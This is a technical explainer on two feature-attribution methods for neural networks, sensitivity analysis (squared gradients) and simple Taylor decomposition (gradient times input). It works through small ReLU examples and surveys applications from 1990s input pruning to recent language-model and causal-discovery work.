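# Sensitivity analysis and simple Taylor decomposition as explanations of neural network decisions

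## What feature attribution asks of a neural network

Sensitivity analysis and simple Taylor decomposition are two methods for explaining a single decision of a trained neural network. Both are forms of feature attribution, which gives each input feature (a pixel, a word, a blood-test value) a number for its part in one output. Both rely on the gradient, the vector of partial derivatives of that output with respect to the features. Sensitivity analysis squares the derivatives, while simple Taylor decomposition uses them to split the output value into one term per feature. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) presented both in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* before more elaborate methods, one of which builds directly on the Taylor expansion.

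### One output, many features

A trained network is a function that maps an input x = (x₁, …, x_d), a list of d numbers, to one or more output numbers. Attribution deals with one output at a time, so f(x) here means a single number. In a network that sorts photographs into classes, f(x) is usually the logit of one class, such as "boat". The logit is the raw score that the last layer computes for that class, before the softmax function turns the scores S₁, …, S_C of all the classes into probabilities p_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k).

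The choice between logit and probability matters more than it may seem to. The probability of "boat" can rise because the boat score went up, or because the scores of the other classes went down. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, gave this as their reason for using raw scores when they generated images that maximise one class. The derivative of the probability contains the same mixture:

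∂p_c/∂x_i = p_c · (∂S_c/∂x_i − Σ_k p_k · ∂S_k/∂x_i)

If p_c is close to 1, the two terms in the bracket nearly cancel, so the derivative of the probability is close to zero for every feature, even where the logit would change a lot. Sarpong and Commey's (2026) survey of the field, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, also takes the pre-softmax score as f.

The attribution problem is to assign to each feature x_i a relevance score R_i for this f at this x. The explanation is local, meaning that it concerns one photograph and not how the network treats boats in general. Montavon and colleagues add that the features must be ones a person can interpret, such as pixels or words. A score for one coordinate of an abstract word vector is of little use. They also aim only for a functional understanding of the network, meaning how its output depends on its input, and leave its internal workings aside.

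For images, researchers usually display the scores as a heatmap, a picture the same size as the input in which colour represents relevance. Red often marks features that raise the output and blue marks features that lower it. A colour pixel has three input values and therefore three scores, so researchers must choose how to combine them. Simonyan and colleagues keep the largest magnitude, whereas Montavon and colleagues add up the scores when these divide the output value. Viewers can check whether the bright area lies on the object, but for gradient maps the match with regions that a person would pick out is "rough at best", according to *SmoothGrad* (2017). A poor match could be a fault of the attribution method, or the heatmap could be correctly showing that the network relies on the background.

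### Three meanings of "why this output?"

A person who asks why a network produced a certain score may want to know any of the following:

1. What would change the output slightly?
2. How does the output value divide among the features?
3. What would the output be without this feature?

For slight changes, the natural answer is the derivative ∂f/∂x_i, the rate at which the output changes when x_i changes and everything else stays fixed. For a network that detects cars, Montavon and colleagues phrase this question as "what makes this image more/less a car?" and contrast it with the more basic question of what makes it a car at all. The answers can lie in different parts of the image. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, discuss a photograph of a scooter on an empty street. The street is not evidence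 for a scooter, but the scooter score is very sensitive to the pixels there, because painting motorbike-like shapes onto the asphalt would raise it.

To divide the output value among the input features, Samek and colleagues require scores that add up to it, Σ_i R_i = f(x), a property called conservation. They describe the aim as explaining why the function reached its value and not zero. Conservation alone is a weak requirement, because assigning all of f(x) to the top-left pixel would satisfy it. Samek and colleagues also acknowledge that a sensible division needs further criteria.

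Removal is perhaps the most familiar way of thinking about causes. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) traces it to subtractive counterfactual reasoning, the psychologists' term for judging whether something mattered by imagining the situation without it. The paper counts 26 explanation methods that simulate the removal of features. A network with d inputs needs d numbers, so a method cannot simply leave one out. Some methods replace it with a neutral value such as zero, some average the output over many plausible values, and others train a separate model for each subset of features. These choices can lead to different answers about the same feature, and so can the number of features removed at once. When Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) covered parts of an image with grey squares in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural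 Networks*, the heatmap centred on the main subject only when the squares were large.

### The linear model, where the answers already differ

Even in a linear model, f(x) = w·x = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d, the derivative with respect to a feature differs from that feature's contribution. The derivative with respect to x_i is w_i for every input, whereas feature i contributes w_i x_i to the sum. The two quantities can rank the features in opposite orders.

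Ancona and colleagues illustrate this with two investments. Capital after ten years is C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the sums invested. Someone deciding where to invest the next dollar should compare the derivatives, 1.05 and 10, and choose the second investment. If this person had invested 100,000 dollars in the first and 1,000 in the second, the final capital would be 115,000 dollars, with 105,000 from the first and 10,000 from the second. (The paper gives the last figure as 1,000, which must be a slip, since the parts would not add up to its total.) The second investment has by far the higher return but accounts for less than a tenth of the final capital.

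Researchers interpret even this case differently. Simonyan and colleagues find it "easy to see" that the size of w_i defines the importance of pixel i in a linear model. Samek and colleagues object that w_i does not involve the actual pixel. If x_i measures the presence of some local pattern, they argue, the pattern should count as relevant only when it is present and has a positive weight. A pixel with value zero and a huge weight would rank at the top by the first measure and contribute nothing by the second. The two groups use the word "importance" for different questions, so they have no mathematical dispute.

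If removing a feature means setting it to zero, the output of the linear model drops by exactly w_i x_i, so removal and division agree. If it means replacing the feature with a reference value x̃_i, the drop is w_i(x_i − x̃_i). This is the standard definition of a contribution in linear models, relative to a reference input x̃, but *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) points out that nonlinear models need a new one. The contribution depends on the reference. The 1,000 dollars in the second investment contributed 10,000 compared with an investor who put nothing anywhere, but nothing compared with one who also put 1,000 dollars there.

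### ReLU units, the gradient and linear regions

A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant (its bias) and applies a nonlinear activation function. Without the activation function, the layers together would compute only a linear function plus a constant. According to *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2023), the most common activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(u) = max(0, u). A ReLU is active if its output is positive and inactive if it is zero.

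A network small enough to check by hand will serve as the running example. It has two inputs, two hidden ReLU units and no biases:

f(x) = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

At the input x = (1, 4) the two weighted sums are 2·1 + 4 = 6 and 1 − 4 = −3. The hidden values are therefore 6 and 0, and the output is f(x) = 6.

Backpropagation computes the gradient by applying the chain rule from the output back towards the input, reusing intermediate results. In training, it differentiates the network's error with respect to the weights. For attribution, the weights stay fixed and it differentiates the chosen output with respect to the input. In the example, the output changes one for one with each hidden value. An active ReLU has slope 1, so the first unit passes its weights (2, 1) back unchanged. An inactive ReLU has slope 0, so the second unit multiplies its weights (1, −1) by zero. The sum, (2,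 1), is the gradient at (1, 4). The ReLU has a kink at u = 0 and therefore no derivative there, so Simonyan and colleagues use the value 0. One backward pass computes the derivatives for all input features. Removing features is slower because it takes at least one new run of the network for each feature or group of features, and Ancona and colleagues mention methods of this kind that take hours for a single image.

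The on-off behaviour of the units also gives the function its overall shape. As long as no unit switches between active and inactive, every step of the computation is linear (up to constants, where there are biases), and so is the whole. The input space therefore falls into linear regions, one for each pattern of active and inactive units according to *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019), though neighbouring regions sometimes happen to share the same formula. The example has four:

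| Active hidden units | Where | f(x) in this region | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| first only | 2x₁ + x₂ > 0 and x₁ < x₂ | 2x₁ + x₂ | (2, 1) |
| both | 2x₁ + x₂ > 0 and x₁ > x₂ | 3x₁ | (3, 0) |
| second only | 2x₁ + x₂ < 0 and x₁ > x₂ | x₁ − x₂ | (1, −1) |
| neither | 2x₁ + x₂ < 0 and x₁ < x₂ | 0 | (0, 0) |

The input (1, 4) lies in the region of the first row. The gradient jumps to (3, 0) on the other side of the line x₁ = x₂, so small changes to the second feature no longer affect the output there. A gradient describes the function in only one region, and real networks have far more regions than this example. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) reviews theoretical work which found that deep networks can have exponentially more regions than shallow networks with the same number of parameters.

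### The first-order Taylor expansion

A gradient becomes a prediction through the first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces a function near some point x̃ by the linear function with the same value and slopes there:

f(x) ≈ f(x̃) + Σ_i ∂f/∂x_i(x̃) · (x_i − x̃_i)

Simonyan and colleagues justified their gradient maps by arguing that, near a given image, the class score behaves approximately like a linear model whose weights are the derivatives. Simple Taylor decomposition also uses a linear approximation, but expands around a point x̃ where the output is zero. Each input variable's score is the derivative at x̃ multiplied by the difference between the variable's value and its value at x̃. Either explanation can only be as good as the linear approximation is for its purpose.

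In the running example, the expansion of f at (1, 4) stays exact as x₁ increases from 1 until it reaches 4, where the second unit switches on. At x₁ = 1.1, the expansion gives 6 + 2·0.1 = 6.2, which is exactly the network's output because the input is still in the same region. At x₁ = 5, the expansion gives 14, while the network outputs 14 + 1 = 15. With smooth activation functions, the error would instead grow gradually, through the higher-order terms that the expansion leaves out.

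### Where one number per feature falls short

Interactions between features prevent any attribution method from satisfying everybody. Sarpong and Commey use the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1), where the output is 1. Setting either x₁ or x₂ to zero lowers the output by 1, and so does setting both to zero. To match all three changes, the scores would need R₁ = 1, R₂ = 1 and R₁ + R₂ = 1, which is impossible.

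Ancona and colleagues proved this more generally for five methods, including gradient times input (the derivative at the input multiplied by the input value) and removing one feature at a time. The scores match the effect of removing every possible subset of features if and only if the model behaves linearly, in which case all five methods give the same scores. Their intuition is that one number per feature is too few to record how features act together.

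Attributions for the product function also depend on the reference input. Sarpong and Commey compute them with integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient along a path from a reference input to the actual one and multiplies the average by the difference between the two. From the reference (0, 0), each feature receives ½. From (1, 0), the first receives 0 and the second 1, since only x₂ has changed. Both results are correct, but they compare the input with different references, so a heatmap is incomplete without its reference.

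### How to judge the scores

Nobody has a list of correct relevance scores for a large network, so researchers evaluate attribution methods indirectly. They can analyze a method's definition mathematically to work out what its scores can and cannot capture. In removal tests, they delete the features with the highest scores and measure how far the output falls. They can also build a task in which they know what the network must rely on, and check whether the scores identify it. Other tests scramble the network's weights or alter the input slightly to see whether the scores respond as they should. In language models, researchers can replace an internal activation and compare the measured effect with the estimate from the gradient. User studies test whether people do better at a real task when they see the scores.

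These tests are likely to disagree. A removal test favours scores designed to measure the effect of removal, so a method that measures the effect of slight changes can do badly on it even when its calculations are correct. Deleting pixels may also produce an image unlike any in the training data, and the output may then fall even if the pixels were unimportant. Ancona and colleagues warn that people tend to prefer explanations close to their own expectations. People may therefore mark down a heatmap that correctly shows a network relying on the wrong part of an image. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) accepts that different methods may measure different things, and concludes that a claim about stable explanations means little unless it names the method, much as a claim of statistical significance means little without the test. Measures of faithfulness,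 which is how well scores match what the output depends on, can also disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Tomsett and colleagues in which several popular measures correlated only weakly, and the method that ranked first on one often ranked last on another.

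## Sensitivity analysis: scoring features by the squared gradient

Sensitivity analysis rates a feature by how strongly the output responds when the feature changes a little. Montavon and colleagues define the relevance score of feature i as the squared partial derivative of the output, taken at the input x whose output needs explaining:

R_i = (∂f/∂x_i)²

The score is never negative. It depends on the feature's own value only indirectly, because that value is part of the input at which the derivative is evaluated.

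### From one backward pass to a score

The computation has five steps:

1. Run the network forward on x and keep the intermediate values. In a ReLU network these show which units are active.
2. Choose one output, usually the logit of the predicted class. The logit of any other class works too.
3. Run backpropagation from that output to the input.
4. Square each derivative.
5. If several input numbers belong to one feature, as the three colour values of a pixel do, combine their scores.

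In the running example, the gradient at the input (1, 4) is (2, 1), so the scores are (4, 1). Feature x₁ gets the higher score although its value is only a quarter of x₂'s. Raising the output by 0.1 would require adding 0.05 to x₁ or 0.1 to x₂. Simonyan and colleagues similarly interpret a large derivative in an image as marking a pixel that needs little change to affect the class score a lot.

### What the scores add up to

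The sum of the scores is the squared length of the gradient:

Σ_i R_i = Σ_i (∂f/∂x_i)² = ‖∇f(x)‖²

At (1, 4) the scores add up to 4 + 1 = 5, while the output is 6. The sum of the scores has no fixed relation to the output, so the difference is not an approximation error. At (2, 8) the output is 12, but the scores are still (4, 1) and add up to 5, because the input lies in the same linear region as (1, 4). At (4, 1) the output is also 12, but both hidden units are active, so the scores are (9, 0) and add up to 9.

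The scores divide the output's rate of change among the features. The output rises fastest along the gradient, and a small step of length ε in that direction raises it by about ε·‖∇f(x)‖. In that step feature i moves by ε·g_i/‖∇f(x)‖, where g_i is ∂f/∂x_i, and adds ε·g_i²/‖∇f(x)‖ to the rise. Its share of the rise is therefore its squared derivative divided by the sum of all the squared derivatives. At (1, 4), x₁ accounts for four fifths of the rise and x₂ for one fifth. Absolute values would give two thirds and one third, which is also a reason to square the derivatives instead of just dropping their signs.

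Montavon and colleagues base their distinction between "more/less a car" and "a car" on this identity. Suppose the car logit of a photograph is 10. The scores show which pixels would move it to 10.1 or 9.9. Another photograph with the same gradient would get the same heatmap even if its car logit were 2. A photograph without any car also gets a "car" heatmap, with no negative scores, because changing its pixels could make it look slightly more like a car. In *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP*, Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016) likewise note that, for text, the squared gradient norm has no direct relation to the amount of evidence for a category.

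### Pixels, words and datasets

Researchers use several versions of the score. For a single input number, the absolute derivative |g_i| produces the same ranking as the square. Squaring only widens the gaps, so a heatmap of squares usually has fewer bright spots. Once a feature consists of several numbers, the way of combining them can change the ranking. Consider two pixels, A and B, with these derivatives for red, green and blue:

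| Way of combining | Pixel A: (3, 0, 0) | Pixel B: (2, 2, 2) | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of squares | 9 | 12 | B |
| L2 norm (square root of the sum of squares) | 3 | 3.46 | B |
| Largest absolute value | 3 | 2 | A |

Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest absolute value and also averaged ten maps per photograph, computed from cropped and mirrored copies. Summing the squares instead has the advantage that the pixel scores still add up to the squared gradient norm.

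Text needs more pooling because each word enters the network as many numbers. Arras and colleagues explained a network that sorted newsgroup posts by topic. It read up to 400 words, each represented by an embedding, a vector of 300 numbers, so one post could have 120,000 derivatives. They scored each word by the sum of its 300 squared derivatives and, for comparison, by the L2 norm. Both scores rank the words identically, so the exponent matters only when someone uses the size of the scores. They then used the scores as weights to combine a post's word vectors into one. The L2 norm produced dense and partly overlapping topic clusters, while the squares separated the topics better.

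Averaging the squared derivatives over many inputs gives a summary of the model instead of a local explanation. Rasmussen, Madsen and colleagues (2011), in *Visualization of nonlinear kernel models in neuroimaging by sensitivity maps*, studied these summaries, called sensitivity maps, for brain-scan classifiers that used kernel methods, not neural networks. The derivatives must be squared before they are averaged so that opposite signs don't cancel. In the running example, the derivative with respect to x₂ is 1 at (1, 4) and −1 at (1, −4). Their average is 0, as if x₂ had no effect, but the average of their squares is 1.

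### The missing sign

Squaring the gradient removes its sign, so the scores don't show whether raising a feature would raise or lower the output. At (1, −4) the gradient is (1, −1), so both features score 1, although raising x₁ would raise the output and raising x₂ would lower it. A doctor who learns that a risk estimate is sensitive to blood pressure would also want to know whether higher pressure raises the risk.

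Arras and colleagues illustrate this with a post about space travel that contains the word "ride". Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output value back through the layers, gave "ride" a strongly negative score for classes other than motorcycles. Sensitivity analysis gave it a mildly positive score. They conclude that sensitivity analysis does not clearly separate words that support a class from words that count against it.

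Keeping the sign of the derivative would solve only part of this problem. A positive derivative for a pixel means that brightening it would raise the logit. If the network uses a dark tyre as evidence for a car, the tyre's pixels may well have negative derivatives, even though they support the classification. A word has 300 derivatives, each with its own sign. To get one sign per word, a method has to combine the derivatives with the word vector, as gradient times input does.

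### The choice of units

Sensitivity scores also depend on the units of the features. Suppose someone replaces x_i by x_i′ = c·x_i and adjusts the network so that it still computes the same output. A change of one new unit is now only 1/c of an old unit, so the derivative shrinks by a factor of c and the score by its square:

R_i′ = (∂f/∂x_i′)² = R_i / c²

Measuring a length in centimetres instead of metres divides its score by 10,000. If the running example uses x₁′ = 10·x₁ in place of x₁, the same function becomes ReLU(0.2·x₁′ + x₂) + ReLU(0.1·x₁′ − x₂), and the input (1, 4) becomes (10, 4). The output is still 6, but the scores change from (4, 1) to (0.04, 1). The ranking of the two features has reversed, although the model's behaviour has not changed.

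This problem is mild for images, because all the pixels have the same unit. It is serious for a patient record with age in years and a blood value in milligrams, where a step that changes both has no natural length. A common remedy is to multiply each derivative by the feature's standard deviation before squaring. Rescaling a feature by a factor c then leaves its score unchanged, but the scores depend on the dataset used to compute the standard deviations. The product x_i · ∂f/∂x_i is also unaffected by rescaling, though it depends on where the feature's scale has its zero.

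### Scoring a hidden neuron

The same backward pass also gives the derivative of the output with respect to every hidden neuron. A neuron with activation h_j gets the score R_j = (∂f/∂h_j)². In the running example the output is h₁ + h₂, so both neurons score 1. At (1, 4), however, their activations are 6 and 0, so setting h₁ to zero would remove the entire output, while setting h₂ to zero would change nothing. The score of h₂ correctly reflects that the output would rise if h₂ did.

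The scores also depend on where in the neuron one takes the derivative. With respect to the weighted sums before the ReLU, they are 1 and 0, because the second sum is −3 and a small change to it leaves the ReLU's output at 0.

Neurons have no natural units, which makes the scaling problem worse. One can multiply the incoming weights and bias of a ReLU neuron by a positive number c and divide its outgoing weights by c. The network still computes the same function, but the neuron's activation becomes c times as large and its score changes from R_j to R_j/c². Differences in raw scores between neurons therefore partly reflect how training happened to distribute the weights.

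Some researchers use "the sensitivity of a hidden neuron" to mean a different derivative, ∂h_j/∂x_i, which shows how the neuron responds to the inputs but not whether it affects the output. At (1, 4), the squared derivatives are (4, 1) for h₁ and (0, 0) for h₂.

### From pruning inputs to explaining photographs

Sensitivity analysis is older than deep learning. In the 1990s, researchers wanted to know which inputs they could remove from a small network, and an input that barely affected the outputs might be removable. *Determining the Significance of Input Parameters using Sensitivity Analysis* (Engelbrecht, Cloete and Zurada, 1995) is one example of this work. For the squared derivative, Arras and colleagues cite Dimopoulos and colleagues (1995), who proposed sensitivity criteria for choosing networks that generalise well, and Gevrey and colleagues (2003), who compared ways of measuring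 the contribution of variables in the journal *Ecological Modelling*. Montavon and colleagues mention other scientific uses, in medical diagnosis and in predicting mutagenicity, the tendency of a chemical to cause mutations.

The term "saliency map" also had another meaning in this period. In *Visualization of Neural Networks Using Saliency Maps* (1995), Mørch, Kjems and colleagues trained networks on PET scans, which are three-dimensional images of brain activity. Eight people had eight scans each while moving their eyes at different rates, and the network had to predict the rate. The saliency of a voxel (a pixel in three dimensions) was the increase in the network's training error when the voxel was removed. Computing this exactly would have required retraining the network for each of 34,863 voxels, so they instead estimated the increase with a Taylor expansion, without retraining. The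 first-order term alone gave almost the same map as the full calculation without retraining, and the most salient region was the visual cortex. The estimate became worse when they reduced the number of voxels. Their map estimated how removing a voxel would affect the error over the whole training set, whereas sensitivity analysis measures how a slight change in the input affects one output.

Explanations of single decisions came later. In 2010, Baehrens and colleagues differentiated a classifier's class probability. Simonyan and colleagues, who cite that work as an earlier use of a similar technique, then computed the gradient of the class score for a deep network trained on 1.2 million photographs from 1,000 classes.

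Simonyan and colleagues tested whether the maps located the object by entering the ILSVRC-2013 object localisation challenge. They used the pixels with the top 5 per cent of gradient values as a sample of the object's colours and those in the bottom 30 per cent as a sample of the background. A standard segmentation program then separated the object from the background. The method had an error of 46.4 per cent, against 29.9 per cent for the winner. This was a respectable result for a method trained without marked object locations, and it was better than their entry of the previous year, which was trained on locations and had an error of 50.0 per cent. But the result depended partly on the segmentation program, which they added because they expected the gradient to highlight only the most distinctive part of an object.

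### Where small changes are the real question

The strongest case for sensitivity analysis comes from tasks where someone intends to make small changes. For *NNVA*, Hazarika, Li and colleagues (2019) worked with biologists who had built a simulation of a yeast cell. During mating, a protein gathers on one side of the cell membrane, and the biologists wanted settings of the simulation's 35 parameters that would reproduce this strongly. One run took 2.3 hours on a computing cluster, so Hazarika and colleagues trained a network on 3,000 runs to predict the protein concentration at 400 points around the membrane. The network took a quarter of a second per setting. Its squared derivatives showed the biologists which parameters to adjust.

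For one setting, the two most sensitive parameters were the rates at which the protein is activated and deactivated. Raising the activation rate by 0.05 increased the predicted concentration at the top of the cell, and lowering it decreased the concentration. The deactivation rate had the opposite effect. The same step in a low-scoring parameter changed little. These small steps showed that the two rates work in opposite directions, which the squared scores could not show because squaring removes the sign. The steps confirmed the network's derivatives, but not the simulation's.

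Guided by the sensitivities and their own knowledge, users found eight new parameter settings, and an optimisation procedure helped them find seven more. All fifteen produced high polarisation when Hazarika and colleagues ran the real simulation. The best of them came from the optimisation, so sensitivity analysis alone does not explain the success. The team also ranked the parameters by their average effect on 95 hidden neurons linked to strong polarisation. The top 15 matched an earlier expert analysis, based on a polynomial approximation of the simulation, except that three parameters were one place off.

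The biologists had set a plausible range for each parameter and rescaled it to run from −1 to 1, so a step of 0.05 was always 2.5 per cent of the range. This makes the scores comparable, but they still depend on the ranges chosen. If the biologists doubled the range of one parameter, its score at the same physical setting would quadruple. Hazarika and colleagues report that the ranges of several influential parameters, including both rates, were probably too narrow.

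A 2026 application needs neither the sign nor the size of the score. Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, consider several quantities that change over time and ask which past values directly cause which later ones. They use transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to forecast the next values. Let f be the best possible forecast of one quantity, and assume random noise that is Gaussian with constant variance. Wang and colleagues prove that a past value x_j is a direct cause exactly when its average squared derivative, which they call gradient energy, is positive:

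E[(∂f/∂x_j)²] > 0

If the derivative is zero everywhere, the forecast does not depend on x_j given the other past values. Because the proof also assumes that direct effects never cancel out exactly, x_j cannot be a cause. Conversely, a past value that is not a direct cause adds no information to the others, so its derivative is zero. The other assumptions are that causes act with a delay, that the forecaster's input goes back far enough, and that no unobserved influence creates a false link. Changing the units multiplies the average by a positive number, so a zero average stays zero and the scaling problem does not affect the theorem.

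In practice, a trained network only approximates the best forecast, and its derivatives are almost never exactly zero, so someone must decide which scores are large enough to count. Wang and colleagues keep the few highest scores for each quantity. In their experiments, they also replace the squared gradient with a form of layer-wise relevance propagation that multiplies the input by a modified gradient. On simulated data with known causes, this procedure matched or beat established methods overall, but it found more false links as the number of unobserved variables grew. Because these results support the substitute, the case for squared gradients depends on the proof.

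*Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) uses gradients to explain why a language model predicts a certain word. Liu and colleagues compute the gradient g of the word's logit with respect to the embedding of each earlier token (a word or piece of a word). They score the token by the L2 norm ‖g‖, which is the square root of its sensitivity score. If the embedding shifts by a small δ of length ε, the logit changes by about g·δ. This change is largest when δ points along g, and then equals ε·‖g‖. The norm therefore measures the largest effect that a small shift of a given length can have. In LLaMA-3.2 1B, a small model that Meta released in 2024, Liu and colleagues traced the prediction "liberal" mainly to the word "Columbia" and the prediction "conservative" to "the South". The backward pass for another example took 0.027 seconds on one graphics card, less than half the time of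 the forward pass.

Liu and colleagues also developed one version that explains the whole distribution over next words and another that explains the model's confidence. In a test that deleted the highest-ranked tokens, the better of these two beat the best older method in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. The plain logit version, which is closest to classical sensitivity analysis, beat gradient times input in only 6.

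A "small change" is also harder to interpret for text than for a yeast simulation. A biologist can raise a rate by 2.5 per cent of its range, but a slightly shifted embedding usually doesn't correspond to any word. A prompt writer can only swap, add or delete whole tokens, and the gradient predicts the effect of these edits only as far as the linear approximation holds.

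## Simple Taylor decomposition: from a root point to gradient times input

Sensitivity scores add up to the squared length of the gradient, so they cannot show how an output of 6 divides among the features. Simple Taylor decomposition is meant to show this. It compares the input x with a root point x̃, a reference input where f(x̃) = 0, and splits the difference f(x) − f(x̃), which equals f(x), into one term per feature.

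Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, trace the approach to econometrics. Economists use the Oaxaca method to divide the gap between two groups' average wages among variables such as education, and Bazen and Joutard extended it to nonlinear models with a Taylor expansion. For image classifiers, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced Taylor expansion of the whole function and layer-wise relevance propagation as two ways to divide a classification score among the pixels.

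### Deriving the scores

The first-order expansion around x̃, with everything it leaves out collected in a remainder ε, is

f(x) = f(x̃) + Σ_i ∂f/∂x_i(x̃) · (x_i − x̃_i) + ε

Kauffmann, Müller and Montavon (2018), in *Towards Explaining Anomalies*, label the three parts as the value at the reference point, the linear contributions and the higher-order terms. At a root point the first part is zero. Each linear contribution belongs to a single feature and becomes its score:

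R_i = ∂f/∂x_i(x̃) · (x_i − x̃_i)

Simple Taylor decomposition evaluates the derivative at the root point, whereas sensitivity analysis evaluates it at the input. The decomposition gives a score of zero to any feature that has the same value at both points, however large its derivative.

The scores add up to f(x) − ε. For a smooth function, the remainder starts with the second-order terms:

½ Σ_i Σ_j ∂²f/∂x_i∂x_j(x̃) · (x_i − x̃_i)(x_j − x̃_j)

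Montavon and colleagues (2015) leave these terms out because most of them involve two features at once and it isn't obvious which feature they should be assigned to. The omitted terms can account for the whole output. For example, the product f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ equals 1 at (1, 1). With (0, 0) as the root, both derivatives are zero at the root, so both features score 0 and the remainder is 1. With (1, 0) as the root, the derivatives are (0, 1), the scores are (0, 1) and the remainder is 0.

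In a ReLU network, the second derivatives are zero wherever they exist, but there is still a remainder if a unit switches on or off between the root and the input. The running example, f(x) = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), has an output of 21 at (7, 6), where both units are active. The nearest root is (−1, 2), which lies exactly on the first unit's kink. The calculation has to use the derivatives on the input's side of the kink, where only the first unit is active and they are (2, 1). The derivatives on the other side are zero and would make every score zero. The scores are 2·8 = 16 and 1·4 = 4. They add up to 20, and the missing 1 comes from the second unit, which switches on between the root and the input.

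### Networks that scale with their input

A ReLU network without biases has a root for which the expansion is exact and the scores are easy to compute. Multiply the input by a number t ≥ 0. Every weighted sum in the first layer becomes t times as large, and since ReLU(t·u) = t·ReLU(u), so does every output of that layer. The same argument applies to each later layer, and therefore

f(tx) = t·f(x)

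As t falls from 1 towards 0, the output shrinks to zero in proportion. The weighted sums keep their signs, so no unit switches and the input stays in its linear region. Montavon and colleagues use this to define the root as the limit of t·x as t approaches 0. The gradient there is the same as at x, the difference between the input and the root is x itself, and the remainder is zero. The scores become gradient times input:

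R_i = x_i · ∂f/∂x_i(x), with Σ_i R_i = f(x)

This requires no search for a root, only one backward pass and one multiplication per feature.

Conservation also follows from the scaling property. Differentiating f(tx) = t·f(x) with respect to t and setting t = 1 gives Σ_i x_i · ∂f/∂x_i = f(x). More generally, if a function satisfies f(tx) = tᵏ·f(x), its gradient-times-input scores add up to k·f(x). For example, the product x₁x₂ quadruples when both features double, so k = 2. At (1, 1) its scores are (1, 1), which add up to twice the output.

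In the running example, the gradient at (1, 4) is (2, 1), so gradient times input gives (2, 4). These scores add up to the output of 6. They rank x₂ above x₁, while the sensitivity scores (4, 1) do the reverse, because the output responds more steeply to x₁ but x₂ accounts for more of its value. At (2, 8), the gradient times input scores double along with the output, while the sensitivity scores stay the same.

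Multiplying the gradient by the input also helps with the missing sign. At (1, −4), where the gradient is (1, −1), x₂ scores (−4)·(−1) = +4 because its negative value supports the output. To get a single positive or negative score for a word, one multiplies each number in its embedding by the matching derivative and adds the products.

### Estimating the effect of a zero

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, interpret gradient times input as an estimate of how the output would change if the input were zero. This expansion starts at x instead of at a root. For a single feature, it gives

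f(x) − f(x with x_i = 0) ≈ x_i · ∂f/∂x_i(x)

In the running example, setting x₁ to zero at (1, 4) lowers the output from 6 to 4, a drop equal to its score of 2. Setting x₂ to zero instead lowers the output from 6 to 3. This drop of 3 is smaller than x₂'s score of 4 because the second unit switches on once x₂ falls below 1. Setting both to zero lowers the output to 0. The scores sum exactly to the output, but they only estimate the effect of setting a single feature to zero.

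### A bias makes the choice of root visible

Suppose the first unit has a bias of −3:

f(x) = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 3) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

At (1, 4) the output falls to 3, but the gradient is still (2, 1). Gradient times input still gives (2, 4), which sums to 6, twice the output. The scaling property no longer holds, because doubling the input to (2, 8) triples the output to 9.

Using an explicit root restores conservation, but there are many roots. The origin is one, since f(0, 0) = 0, but it is useless for the expansion because the gradient there is zero. The first unit is inactive, and the second is at its kink, where the derivative is zero by the usual convention. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, raise the same objection to the 2015 paper, which required all biases to be zero or negative so that the origin would always be a root.

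The useful roots lie on the line 2x₁ + x₂ = 3, where the first unit switches off. The expansion is exact for all those in the table, but the scores differ:

| Root point | How to choose it | Scores (R₁, R₂) | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.2, 3.4) | nearest root | (2.4, 0.6) | x₁ |
| (0, 3) | nearest root without negative values | (2, 1) | x₁ |
| (0.5, 2) | on the line to the origin | (1, 2) | x₂ |
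| (−0.5, 4) | change only x₁ | (3, 0) | x₁ |
| (1, 1) | change only x₂ | (0, 3) | x₂ |

Every pair adds up to 3, so conservation cannot decide between them. In general, if one reaches the root by moving from x in some direction −v without leaving the linear region, the scores are

R_i = f(x) · g_i·v_i / Σ_k g_k·v_k

where g_i is the derivative of the output with respect to feature i. The model determines g, and the person who chooses the root determines v. The root (1, 1) has the same x₁ as the input, so all of the change in output comes from x₂. The root (−0.5, 4) has the same x₂, and x₁ gets everything.

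The network without biases also has more than one root point to choose from. The root nearest to (1, 4) is (−1.4, 2.8), which gives the scores (4.8, 1.2). These also add up to 6, but x₁ has the higher score. Gradient times input comes from choosing to shrink all the features together towards zero.

### Sensitivity analysis as a very short Taylor step

The scores for the nearest root, (2.4, 0.6), have the same ratio of 4 to 1 as the sensitivity scores. Within a linear region, the shortest way to reduce the output to zero runs directly against the gradient. The difference x − x̃ is therefore a multiple s of the gradient, and each score is

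R_i = g_i · (s·g_i) = s·g_i²

Here s = 0.6. Montavon and colleagues note in the 2015 paper that, for smooth functions in general, the gradient at the nearest root points in the same direction as x − x̃, so no score can be negative.

They derive sensitivity analysis by taking only a tiny step along this path. Their reference point is ξ = x − δ·∇f(x), where δ is a very small positive number. If the function is linear between the two points, the expansion gives

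f(x) = f(ξ) + Σ_i δ·(∂f/∂x_i)²

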